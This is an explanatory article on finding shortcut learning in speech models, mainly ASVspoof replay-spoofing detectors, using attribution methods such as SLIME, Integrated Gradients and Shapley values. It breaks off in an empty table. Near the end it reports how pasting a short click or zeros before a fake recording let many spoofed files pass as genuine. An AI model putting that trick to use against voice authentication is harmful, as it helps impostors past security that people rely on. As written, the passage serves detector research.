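# Debugging speech models with explanations: finding data errors, spurious cues and shortcut learning

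## Shortcuts and explanations in speech systems

Speech models take a voice recording and return a label, a score or a transcript, and researchers debug them by asking which properties of the recording produced the output. In *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Chettri and Sturm examined detectors that distinguish genuine recordings from ones an attacker plays back through a loudspeaker. They found that a run of exact digital zeros at the start of a file could decide the outcome. Some of the genuine recordings began with such zeros and the replayed ones did not, so part of the detectors' good scores came from an accident of the dataset.

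Faults of this kind are hard to see from outside, because a model that works for the wrong reason can perform as well as a sound one. Explanation methods can help find them. Most produce attributions, which are scores for each part of an input (a stretch of time, a frequency band or a word) that estimate how much that part contributed to one output of the model. If the highest scores fall on a stretch where nobody speaks, the model or the data behind it may be faulty.

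### From sound to score

A microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second, and the list of measurements is the waveform. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) describes a music classifier that takes such a list as input, with 220,500 numbers for ten seconds of sound measured 22,050 times a second. Many models instead start from a spectrogram. To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and computes the energy in each narrow band of frequencies in each window. The results form a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

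In *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-Based Replay Spoofing Detection System*, Chettri, Mishra and colleagues compute a spectrogram from four seconds of audio, using 108-millisecond windows that advance 10 milliseconds at a time. The spectrogram has 400 columns of 865 values each, covering 0 to 8,000 Hz. Because their recordings vary in length, they cut long ones at four seconds and repeat short ones until they fill the spectrogram. The start of a short recording therefore appears again later in the input, which matters when someone tries to identify which moment the model used.

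Speaker verification authenticates a person's claimed identity from a sample of speech (King, 2025, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*). Attackers can try to get past it with synthetic speech, another voice converted to sound like the victim's, or a replayed recording. Spoofing detectors guard against this by deciding whether speech is bona fide (from a real person) or spoofed. Most are trained on data from ASVspoof, a series of public datasets and challenges that began in 2015. Emotion classifiers assign a label such as "angry" or "sad" to an utterance, clinical classifiers estimate whether the speaker has a condition such as Alzheimer's disease, and transcription systems return words.

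A detector with two classes normally returns a single number, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system accepts the recording. A low threshold lets in too many fakes and a high one turns away too many genuine speakers. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, write the two error rates as

FAR = FP / (FP + TN) and FRR = FN / (FN + TP).

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of spoofed recordings that the system accepts, where FP is the number accepted and TN the number rejected. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of bona fide recordings that it rejects, where FN is the number rejected and TP the number accepted. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal. It is 0% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. One of their neural networks, at a threshold of 0.6663, accepted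 74 of 950 spoofed recordings and rejected 59 of 760 bona fide ones. Both rates are just under 8%, which is its EER on those files.

Computing an EER means choosing the threshold after the test, using the correct labels, whereas a bank has to fix its threshold beforehand. On a second set of files, the same network needed a threshold of 0.7467 to balance its errors. More importantly, the EER depends only on how well the scores separate the two classes, so it doesn't show which property of the sound the network used to separate them.

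### Shortcuts, cues and confounds

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on a dataset because of an accidental regularity and fails where that regularity is absent. The property of the recording that the rule uses, such as leading silence, loudness or channel noise, is the spurious cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut exists once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation, so a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given model does not use.

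Speech researchers mostly use "confound" loosely, for any irrelevant property that varies with the label. In causal inference, the word has a narrower sense: a common cause of two things that makes them vary together. Suppose a research team recruits and records patients at a hospital and healthy volunteers at a university. The recruitment site then influences both the diagnosis and the noise in the room, so a model can predict the diagnosis from the noise although neither causes the other.

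Some spurious correlations hold in the world at large. In the survey's standing example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, and a classifier of bird photographs can exploit that. Others arise only from how the data was collected, like the zeros in the replay dataset. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021), a study of silence in a later ASVspoof dataset, mentions a well-known image collection in which every picture of a horse also carried a particular watermark.

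Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using accidental regularities in the data. It lowers the average error on labelled examples, and the labels do not specify how to arrive at them. If an accidental regularity is simpler or less noisy than the intended one, the model tends to learn it first. In speech, the intended signal is often faint (a good loudspeaker changes a voice very little), while a click or a hum is easy to see in the spectrogram.

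Spurious cues in speech data can come from the recording channel, the background or the speaker. Channel cues come from the equipment and file processing. For example, Chettri and colleagues found an abrupt click at the start of 36% of the bona fide training files in ASVspoof 2017, compared with 2.5% of the spoofed ones. As an example of background cues, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, cite work on Alzheimer's detection in which noise from the non-speech segments influenced the predictions. Speaker cues can affect clinical models when recordings of the same patient appear in both the training and test data. The model can then identify the patient and output the diagnosis it learned for them, without detecting any sign of the disease.

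### Why the usual test misses them

Testing on held-out data, the standard safeguard in machine learning, works poorly against shortcuts, as a count of files from ASVspoof 2017 shows. Chettri and colleagues listened to the training and development recordings, in the version that the organisers had already corrected once, and noted which ones contained a telephone keypad tone in the first 200 to 250 milliseconds. Developers use the development set to check a model before its final evaluation. The table breaks down the recordings by label and presence of the tone; the counts without a tone follow by subtraction.

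| | Keypad tone near the start | No keypad tone |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed | 687 in training, 158 in development | 820 in training, 792 in development |
| Bona fide | 0 in training, 0 in development | 1,507 in training, 760 in development |

A detector that treats every keypad tone as proof of spoofing will misclassify a genuine caller who has just pressed a key. The rule causes no errors on the training or development set, because neither contains such a caller. Holding out more files from the same collection would probably not expose the problem, because whatever kept the tones out of the genuine recordings applied to the whole collection.

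A spurious cue can inflate test accuracy even when it doesn't match the label in every file. If the cue and label agree in 95% of files, a model that uses only the cue is right on 95% of the training data. A random split preserves that proportion, so the model is also right on about 95% of the test data. It therefore scores higher than a model that judges the voice itself and is right 90% of the time. On data where the cue is unrelated to the label and both classes are the same size, the first model drops to 50%, while the second may well stay at 90%.

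The dataset lacks genuine recordings that contain a keypad tone, so someone has to supply them. One can paste the tone into genuine recordings and see how the score changes. This is an intervention, a controlled change to the audio or the dataset made to see how the output responds. One can also run a cross-corpus test on recordings that other people collected independently, in the hope that they don't share the accidental link between the tone and the label.

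A poor result on a cross-corpus test does not prove that a model learned a shortcut, however, because a change in recording conditions between training and use can also hurt performance. Sahidullah and colleagues describe this kind of domain shift as a difference between the training and test data in the distribution of audio within at least one class. The ASVspoof 2017 data contain such a shift. Delgado, Todisco and colleagues, in *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0*, count 3 combinations of room, loudspeaker and recording device among the replayed training files and 57 in the evaluation set. In *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing*, Chettri, Mishra and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on the first version of the data, and its EER was about 5% on the development set and 33% on the evaluation set. Unfamiliar loudspeakers and rooms could account for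 much of that gap, but so could cues that held in one set and failed in the other, and the two error rates alone are not enough to tell which.

### Clever Hans

The classic example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof until he reached the answer. He also seemed to know the calendar and some music theory. But he failed when he was blindfolded or when nobody present knew the answer. Sturm recounts in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* that people who asked Hans a question tended to bow slightly and then straighten up at the correct tap, and Hans had learned to start and stop with these movements. It took controlled experiments, which Oskar Pfungst described in 1911, to discover this. Spectators who missed the almost invisible cue took the correct answers as evidence that Hans could do arithmetic.

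Sturm brought the story into audio research with *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), in which two experiments showed that three leading music systems produced excellent scores without using musical knowledge. He calls such a system a "horse". Elsewhere he gives the example of a classifier that named seven musical rhythms with 88% accuracy. Each rhythm in its dataset had a characteristic tempo, so a good estimate of tempo was enough, and accuracy fell to chance when the researchers slightly altered the tempo of the test music. *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) describes a genre recogniser that depended on sound too low for people to hear, so listening carefully to the recordings would not have exposed the problem.

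Sturm also co-wrote several of the ASVspoof studies above, which raise the same concern that a detector's low error rate might come from how the database was built.

### Three questions that often get merged

"Why did the model decide that?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily taken for evidence about another.

An attribution estimates which part of the input mattered, which is a question about the model alone. The estimate may not reflect what the model actually uses.

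Whether a given part of a recording should matter to a model depends on the task and on how the recordings were made, not on the model's internals. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of sorting birds by habitat, where the water in the picture would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. In *On horses in MIR* (2014), Sturm similarly insists that "horse" is not an insult, because a system that relies on confounds may still meet the needs of a particular use. Speech has harder cases, since a long pause can be a symptom of dementia or the result of the interviewer shuffling papers.

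After finding a cue, developers can repair the data, change the training, restrict where the system runs, or leave everything as it is. Knowing the cue does not determine which option is best, and a sensible repair can fall short. For example, the ASVspoof organisers corrected the zero-valued samples in a second version of the dataset, but the keypad tones in the table above come from that corrected version.

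### Three views on how to find the fault

Researchers disagree about where to begin. Some start with attributions, which they think reveal faults that scores miss. Chettri, Mishra and colleagues took this approach when they examined which tenth of each recording most influenced a network's decisions. *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* (2021) also took it, applying an attribution method called SHAP to spoofing detectors.

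A second view is that controlled changes to the audio are the better test. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* measures how well a detector can perform using only the duration of silence, and how much worse strong detectors perform when the silence is trimmed from their training data. Sahidullah and colleagues incorporate controlled changes into a statistical framework that needs only the model's scores, and they argue against relying on error rates alone.

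The third view is that broader data and general augmentation (training on copies of the recordings with added noise, echo or compression) make the diagnosis unnecessary. People more often act on this view than state it. Thibault Langlois came close to stating it in his 2014 reply to Sturm's post. He blamed the datasets for most of the trouble and suggested that a system was less likely to be a horse if it trained on a very large collection and then did well on a separate one.

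These approaches can be combined. Chettri, Mishra and colleagues followed their attributions with two interventions to test whether the highlighted segments really drove the decision. The dispute is over how useful each step is without the others. An intervention requires someone to choose which cue to cut or paste, and an attribution can suggest one that nobody had thought of, provided that it reflects what the model does. Broader data can help even if nobody has identified the cue, but only if the new recordings break the link between cue and label, and a developer who does not know the cue cannot directly check that they do.

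## How attribution methods score parts of a recording

An attribution compares a recording with a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of whatever the model responded to, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). People assign blame in a similar way, calling something a cause if they think things would have gone differently without it. The usual baseline for pictures is a black image, and the obvious counterpart for speech is silence, although silence is sometimes the cue the model is suspected of relying on.

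Some attribution methods need access to the network's internals because they compute gradients or pass a quantity back through its layers. Others only run the model on altered copies of the recording, so they work with any system that returns a score.

### Gradients and relevance

The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output F changes when the input value xᵢ changes slightly. Some developers use the gradient itself as the score. Others multiply it by the input value, just as they would multiply a coefficient by its feature to see what the feature contributed to a linear model:

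aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient method needs the least computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the input values. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with a single input, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of zero even though it alone produced the output. A detector that responds to a click could behave like this. If the click is already loud enough to settle the decision, making it slightly louder barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero.

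Integrated Gradients, the method that they propose, collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over M steps, as the guide *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes. It mixes the baseline and the input in M different proportions, computes the gradient for each mixture, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property the method's inventors call completeness.

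Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the attribution is exactly zero wherever the recording is identical to the baseline, whatever the gradients are. A silent baseline can therefore hide a cue that consists of silence. For example, if a detector relies on the digital zeros at the start of the genuine files in the replay dataset, and a developer explains it with a silent waveform as the baseline, those zeros get a score of zero.

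Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each share again, until it reaches the input. In a common version of the rule, unit j receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼwⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ)] × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the layer above, and Rₖ is the relevance passed down from unit k. The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. If two units feed 3 and −1 into a unit whose relevance is 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to the original 2 (ignoring ε).

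Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes, so two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different attributions. Different methods also sometimes give the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their mathematical survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that this version of LRP matches gradient times input on ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants normally added at each unit).

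### Masking parts of the audio

Occlusion removes one part of the recording at a time and measures how far the score falls. If f(N) is the score with all the segments present, the attribution of segment i is

aᵢ = f(N) − f(N without i)

Occlusion is easy to understand, but it can miss a cue that occurs twice. For example, when a program repeats a short recording to fill the spectrogram, a click at the start of the recording appears twice. If either click is enough for the detector, masking one leaves the detector's score unchanged, so occlusion assigns both clicks zero importance.

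LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) masks several parts at once. It collects the model's scores for many random combinations and fits a simple surrogate model to them, usually a linear one, whose weights serve as the attributions. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, adapted it to sound under the name SoundLIME, or SLIME. They divide the input into stretches of time, bands of frequency or blocks of both. A list z of ones and zeros records which parts are present in an altered copy, and the surrogate g(z) = w·z minimises

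Σ ρ(z) × [C(z) − g(z)]² + Δ(g)

where C(z) is the model's output for that copy and Δ(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight ρ(z) makes copies that resemble the original count for more. *Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music* (2024) gives it as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.

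Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, describe a full procedure for finding the moments that mattered:

1. Cut the recording into M segments of 100 milliseconds. A four-second recording has 40.
2. Choose what fraction p of the segments to mask (0.2, 0.3 or 0.4) and how many segments d each masked block should contain (1, 3 or 5).
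3. Pick a random starting segment and mask d segments from there. Repeat with new starting points until at least M × p segments are masked.
4. Replace the masked segments with zeros or with Gaussian noise. The noise has the same mean as the recording, and its standard deviation is between 0.1 and 1 times the dataset's average.
5. Run the model on the altered copy and record the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the class that the model chose for the original.
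6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are about 3,000 copies.
7. Fit a surrogate that predicts the log-odds from the masks, and read each segment's importance from it.

Log-odds keep differences visible when the model is nearly certain. When the probability falls by only 0.009, from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall from about 6.9 to 4.6.

The surrogate in step 7 can be a linear regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A linear regression gives each segment one weight, whose sign shows whether the segment raised or lowered the score. A forest can also represent combinations, such as a click that matters only when the following pause is intact, but its importances are never negative, so they don't show whether a segment raised or lowered the score. Bolaños and colleagues tested the surrogates on recordings in which they knew where the target sound was, and the forest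 located it best on every dataset. They suggest that linear models can't capture how the segments interact.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the segments and the payout is the model's score. One starts with everything masked, restores the segments one by one and notes how much each adds when it returns. The amount can depend on which segments are already back, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

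φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of segments that does not include i, where |S| is the number of segments in S and n is the total number of segments. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S return before i. Shapley values add up to f(N) − f(none), just as Integrated Gradients scores add up to the model's output for the recording minus its output for their baseline.

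The two methods can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first input, which is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the actual inputs. The Shapley calculation credits half to each input, because neither raises the output on its own. The researchers concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

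With n segments there are 2ⁿ sets to score, which is more than a trillion for 40 segments. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the values from a sample of masks. Like LIME, it fits a linear surrogate, but it weights each mask by

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| segments out of n. Masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing get the most weight. The method also requires the intercept to equal the score of the fully masked recording, and the intercept and weights together to equal the score of the original. Bolaños and colleagues dropped the requirement on the intercept because it made their results significantly worse. A recording with nothing left in it is unlike anything in the training data, so its score is probably a poor anchor.

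### An example with three segments

Suppose a spoofing detector receives a recording with an opening silence (A), a spoken phrase (B) and a closing silence (C). It returns the log-odds that the recording is spoofed. A developer masks the segments with neutral noise in every combination and gets these invented scores:

| Segments left in place | Score | Probability of "spoofed" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
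| A | 2 | 88% |
| B | 0.5 | 62% |
| C | 0 | 50% |
| A and B | 3 | 95% |
| A and C | 2 | 88% |
| B and C | 0.5 | 62% |
| A, B and C | 3 | 95% |

Occlusion uses only the last four rows. Masking A lowers the score from 3 to 0.5, masking B lowers it to 2, and masking C does nothing, so the attributions are 2.5, 1 and 0. For the Shapley values, the developer goes through the six orders in which the segments can return:

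| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The occlusion scores add up to 3.5, although the recording scored 3. Segment A alone scores 2, segment B alone scores 0.5, and together they add another 0.5. Masking either segment removes this extra 0.5, so occlusion counts it twice. The Shapley calculation splits it equally between them.

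A linear surrogate can reproduce either result. If all eight rows count equally in the fit, its coefficients are 2.25, 0.75 and 0, which match the Shapley values exactly because no effect here depends on all three segments at once. If the developer gives nearly all the weight to the original and the three copies with one segment masked, the coefficients approach 2.5, 1 and 0. The choice of ρ in LIME therefore affects the answer even without sampling error.

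All these calculations suggest that, on this recording, the detector relies mainly on the opening silence and ignores the closing one. The Shapley calculation attributes three quarters of the score to the opening silence, and with the phrase masked, the detector still gives the recording an 88% probability of being fake. The scores do not show which property of the silence matters (its length, its background noise or a run of zero-valued samples), or whether the detector behaves this way on other recordings. To find out, the developer would have to change those properties one at a time and in many files.

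The output scale affects how large the effect looks. Masking A lowers the log-odds 2.5 times as much as masking B does. It lowers the probability by 33 percentage points, more than four times the 7-point drop from masking B.

### Which input, and in what units

A developer can attribute a speech model's output to the waveform, to a spectrogram or to an internal representation. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainability for Speech Models* that this choice limits what an explanation can show. People can rarely see pitch or individual speech sounds in a waveform, so waveform explanations mostly concern time. A spectrogram separates time from frequency and lets an expert relate a highlighted region to a hum or a vowel. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compressed description of the spectrum that many older systems use, also cover both dimensions, but a given coefficient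 is hard to connect with anything audible.

An analyst can score a recording in a different format from the one the model takes as input. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, study wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech network that takes waveforms. To get scores by frequency, they add a step before the network that converts a spectrogram into a waveform, and then attribute to the spectrogram. They also score the output of the network's first block of layers, which they call the CNN embedding, in 20-millisecond steps. These scores can indicate when something important happened, but the embedding's dimensions do not correspond to named frequencies.

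The next choice is how finely to divide the input. At 16,000 measurements per second, a four-second waveform has 64,000 values, and each one alone has a tiny, noisy effect. Shen and colleagues masked 10 milliseconds at a time, the finest division their computers could handle. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon recommend at least 100 milliseconds so that a person can hear what a highlighted segment contains. A segment that long can contain both a click and the start of a word. Time segments alone can't separate the two, but blocks of time and frequency might. *audioLIME* (2020) instead uses software to separate a recording into its sound sources, then switches those on and off. The method was made for music, but a speech recording could be divided the same way, into a voice and the noise behind it.

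Phonemes (the individual sounds of a language) and words are easier to understand than arbitrary segments. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024) use transcription software to find the start and end of each word, then apply occlusion or LIME to the words. In one example, a model has to identify an action, an object and a location from the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The word "up" gets the highest score for the action "increase" (0.545), and "bedroom" gets 0.997 for the location.

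Word units can miss shortcuts that lie outside the words. Pastor and colleagues leave pauses and the ends of recordings out of the explanation because they assume that sound without meaning does not affect the classification. In the three-segment example, their method would give the phrase a score of 1 and the opening silence no score, so the explanation would look sensible. Anyone who uses word units for debugging needs to add the gaps between words as separate units.

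Another objection to word units, raised by Fucci and colleagues, is that models process speech in much shorter frames, and masking whole words assumes in advance that words are what matters. They recommend scoring the smallest units first, then adding up the scores by phoneme or word. The non-speech parts of the recording still get scores this way, but fine-grained scores may be too unstable to add up. Shen and colleagues found that adding them up did not make them more consistent between training runs, whereas masking whole words gave acceptable consistency on commands like the one above.

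### What to put in place of the missing sound

Masking always replaces one sound with another, because the model still needs an input. Pastor and colleagues set masked words to zero instead of cutting them out, because a shorter recording might itself change the prediction. Zeros are a reasonable replacement for a word, but they can't remove a silence that already consists of zeros. In the three-segment example, if the opening silence were digital zeros, masking it with zeros would not change the model's score, so A would get no attribution. Masking it with noise would reveal the model's reliance on the silence. But noise is a bad mask for a detector that responds to channel noise, since each masked segment could add more of the cue.

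Zero can also mean something other than silence. Many models take a spectrogram on a logarithmic scale, normalised so that zero corresponds to average energy. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, warn that filling a quiet part of such a spectrogram with zeros may make it louder. They compared five fillings on a network that detects singing: zero, the dataset's lowest value, the excerpt's lowest value, the excerpt's average value, and noise. For seven of eight excerpts, no segment ranked among the three most important under all five fillings.

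To compare the fillings, they built excerpts of ten segments, exactly three of which contained singing, and kept 656 that the network had classified correctly. They left out the dataset minimum because it had given unstable results. The three highest-scoring segments were the three with singing in 34% of excerpts when the filling was the average, 24% with zero, 18% with noise and 7% with the excerpt's own minimum. That last filling is nearly silent, and it presumably did worst because a sudden gap is a strong signal to the network. However, this comparison assumes that the network uses the singing, and a search for shortcuts has to question that assumption. Bolaños and colleagues found that the better filling depended on the model. Noise worked better for a model that counts drum beats, and zeros worked better for one that recognises everyday sounds.

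Some of the difficulty comes from defining what it means for part of a recording to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to score an incomplete input. One fills the gaps with reference values regardless of the surrounding input, and the other averages the model's output over realistic inputs that share the remaining parts. The two agree only when the parts are statistically independent, which neighbouring stretches of speech are not. Audio researchers mostly use the first because the second requires a good model of what speech could plausibly fill the gap. A developer using the first can at least repeat the analysis with different reference values. If the same segment stands out with both zeros and noise, the choice of values is less likely to be the reason.

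### Altering how the speech sounds

Pitch, speaking rate and echo run through a whole recording, so no mask over a stretch of time can remove them. Pastor and colleagues handle these paralinguistic features (aspects of speech other than the words) by altering the entire recording. For a feature p and a class k, the attribution is the average fall in the probability of k over a set of altered copies x̃:

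r(x, p) = average of [f(k | x) − f(k | x̃)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means the alterations lowered the probability on average, and a value near zero usually means they made little difference. The alterations stretch or compress the recording by up to 45% without changing its pitch, shift the pitch by up to five semitones either way, add white noise at 11 levels, and simulate echo in rooms of five sizes. Speeding up and slowing down get separate scores, as do raising and lowering the pitch.

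In one example, a model labels the sentence "What am I gonna do, huh?" as sad. Changing the speed gives scores of 0.97 and 0.81 for the two directions, while the pitch scores are only 0.01 and 0.17. The model is sensitive to tempo here, which scores for individual words would not have shown. Across 50 recordings that the model labelled as sad, speed again mattered more than pitch.

These scores measure how sensitive the model is to a change, which is not quite the same as how much it relies on the original property. Heavy noise can lower the probability of "increase" by making the word "up" inaudible, even if the model never used the background noise. The average also depends on the range of alterations. Nine of the 11 noise levels have a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels or less, so the noise score mainly reflects loud noise. Pastor and colleagues also plot the scores at each level, which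 are more informative for debugging than the average.

### Cost in model runs

The table gives approximate costs for explaining one output on a four-second recording in 40 segments.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Occlusion | 41 runs |
| LIME or KernelSHAP with 3,000 masks | 3,000 runs |
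| Exact Shapley values | about 1.1 trillion runs |
| All the paralinguistic alterations of Pastor and colleagues | 55 runs |

Fitting the surrogate takes almost no time compared with running the model. The number of masks is harder to choose. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon used 1,000 for one-second excerpts in ten segments, and Pastor and colleagues used the same number for words. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues repeated SLIME five times on each excerpt, also with ten segments, and needed about 50,000 masks before the top three segments stayed nearly the same across repeats. But there are only 1,024 ways to mask ten segments, so 50,000 random masks repeat each one about 49 times on average. With so few segments and a fixed filling, running every mask once takes less computation than using 50,000 random ones and removes the sampling error.

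## The case for attributions: shortcuts they have exposed

The main argument for attributions is that they can lead researchers to a cue nobody had thought to test. The digital zeros in ASVspoof 2017 are the best example in speech.

### Zeros at the start of genuine files

Chettri and Sturm found the zeros while studying Gaussian mixture models, which describe the short frames of sound in each class with a sum of bell curves. A detector of this kind fits one model to genuine frames and another to spoofed frames. It then scores a recording of T frames by

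Λ = (1/T) × Σ [log p(xₜ | genuine) − log p(xₜ | spoofed)]

Because the score is an average, each frame's exact contribution is its term divided by T, so no masks or surrogate are needed to estimate it. Chettri and Sturm plotted the terms for a genuine file that their best detector had scored at 14.66. Frames 3 to 6 had an extremely low probability under the spoofed model, since the spoofed recordings contained no such opening. A few frames like this can determine the outcome. In a file of 100 frames, four with terms of 500 each raise the average by 20, whatever the voice sounds like.

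They then added those frames to every test file. The best detector's EER rose from 14.8% to 44.4%, close to chance, because the fakes now had the same mark as the genuine files. With five of the six types of acoustic feature they tried, the EER ended between 34% and 44%. With the sixth, it rose only from 17.8% to 18.7%. Cutting the first 60 milliseconds from all files and retraining raised the EERs by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, a rough measure of how much the opening had helped.

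Delgado and colleagues corrected the anomalies in version 2.0, but some of the zeros remained. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm later found that 288 of its 1,507 genuine training files still began with more than 10 milliseconds of zeros, while none of the spoofed ones did.

### What SLIME highlighted in the corrected data

Chettri, Mishra and colleagues trained a convolutional network on version 2.0, adapting the design of the strongest single network in the 2017 challenge. The new network had nine convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and its EER was 7.6% on the development set and 10.6% on the evaluation set. They divided each four-second spectrogram into ten 400-millisecond segments and ran SLIME with 2,000 masks per recording.

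Each explanation describes one decision, so they explained every file in the dataset and counted how often each segment received the highest weight. The table covers the files that the network classified correctly with more than 70% confidence.

| | First 400 ms | Eight middle segments | Last 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed, training | 1,208 | 0 | 296 |
| Spoofed, evaluation | 1,489 | 0 | 1,668 |
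| Genuine, training | 13 | 1,477 | 15 |
| Genuine, evaluation | 49 | 1,186 | 30 |

No middle segment ranked first in any spoofed file. The last segment probably scores highly because the repeated opening of a short recording can fall there. A parallel analysis with ten frequency bands was much less informative because the weights were spread over the whole range.

The researchers then listened to 50 spoofed training files chosen at random. Most had no silence in the first 400 milliseconds, and 36 had something like a keypad tone there, usually overlapping the speech.

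Two interventions tested whether the network's decisions depended on the opening. The first took the spoofed files that the network had detected and replaced their first and last segments with the opening of a genuine file. The EER rose to 34.1% on the development set and 29.8% on the evaluation set. Swapping two middle segments would have been a useful control. The second took the spoofed files that the network had accepted as genuine and trimmed the beginning so that speech started within the first 400 milliseconds. The EER fell to 5.9% and 7.8%. This trimming can't be used as a defence, because it requires knowing which accepted recordings are fake, but the result supports the explanation.

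### From a place to a cue

SLIME had identified a place in the recording where several things were happening. To find out which mattered, Chettri, Benetos and Sturm inspected all 4,724 training and development recordings and the 1,298 genuine evaluation recordings. They then tested the candidate cues on five detectors, including a network with the same design as the 2018 one.

The keypad tones in the replayed recordings had little effect on the network's decisions, though they were an obvious possible cue. The people collecting the recordings had joined genuine utterances into a chain with a tone at each boundary, played the chain through a loudspeaker and used the tones to cut it up again. When Chettri, Benetos and Sturm removed the first 250 milliseconds from spoofed files with a tone, the network's classification changed for only 3 of 136.

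The clicks in genuine files mattered more. Removing the first 100 milliseconds changed the network's verdict on 118 of 513 genuine evaluation files. Trimming everything before and after the speech had a much larger effect, raising the share of genuine evaluation files the network rejected from 11% to 51%. About 60% of genuine training files have non-speech in the first 300 milliseconds, whereas 69% of spoofed ones already contain speech by then. The network seems to have learned largely to associate a short delay before speech with genuine recordings.

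SLIME had largely missed the genuine side of this rule. It ranked the opening first in only 13 of 1,505 genuine training files, and in the three most confident genuine files no segment had a weight above 0.042, compared with up to 0.507 in the spoofed ones. A likely reason is that masking replaces the opening silence with average energy, so the file still lacks the speech at the start that would trigger a "spoofed" verdict, whereas trimming the silence moves the first word there. Explanations based on masks can therefore give little weight to any segment when a decision depends on something being absent.

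An attacker could use these cues without understanding the network. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm copied a 100-millisecond click from one training file to the start of the 10,722 spoofed evaluation files that the network had detected, and 4,909 of them passed as genuine. When they used a burst of white noise as loud as the recording instead, 4,583 passed. A second, smaller network accepted every fake it had previously detected when the file had 100 milliseconds of zeros at a random point.

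### Trimming the recordings

They fixed this by discarding all audio before the first word and after the last, both when training the model and when using it. They marked the boundaries by hand for the training and development files and used speech-detection software for the test files. The boundaries and the lists of affected files are publicly available as *Speech endpoint annotations and artefact details for ASVspoof 2017 version 2.0 dataset* (2020). The table gives EERs on the evaluation set before and after an attacker pastes in the click.

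| Detector | Trained on full recordings | Same, with click | Trained on trimmed recordings | Same, with click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
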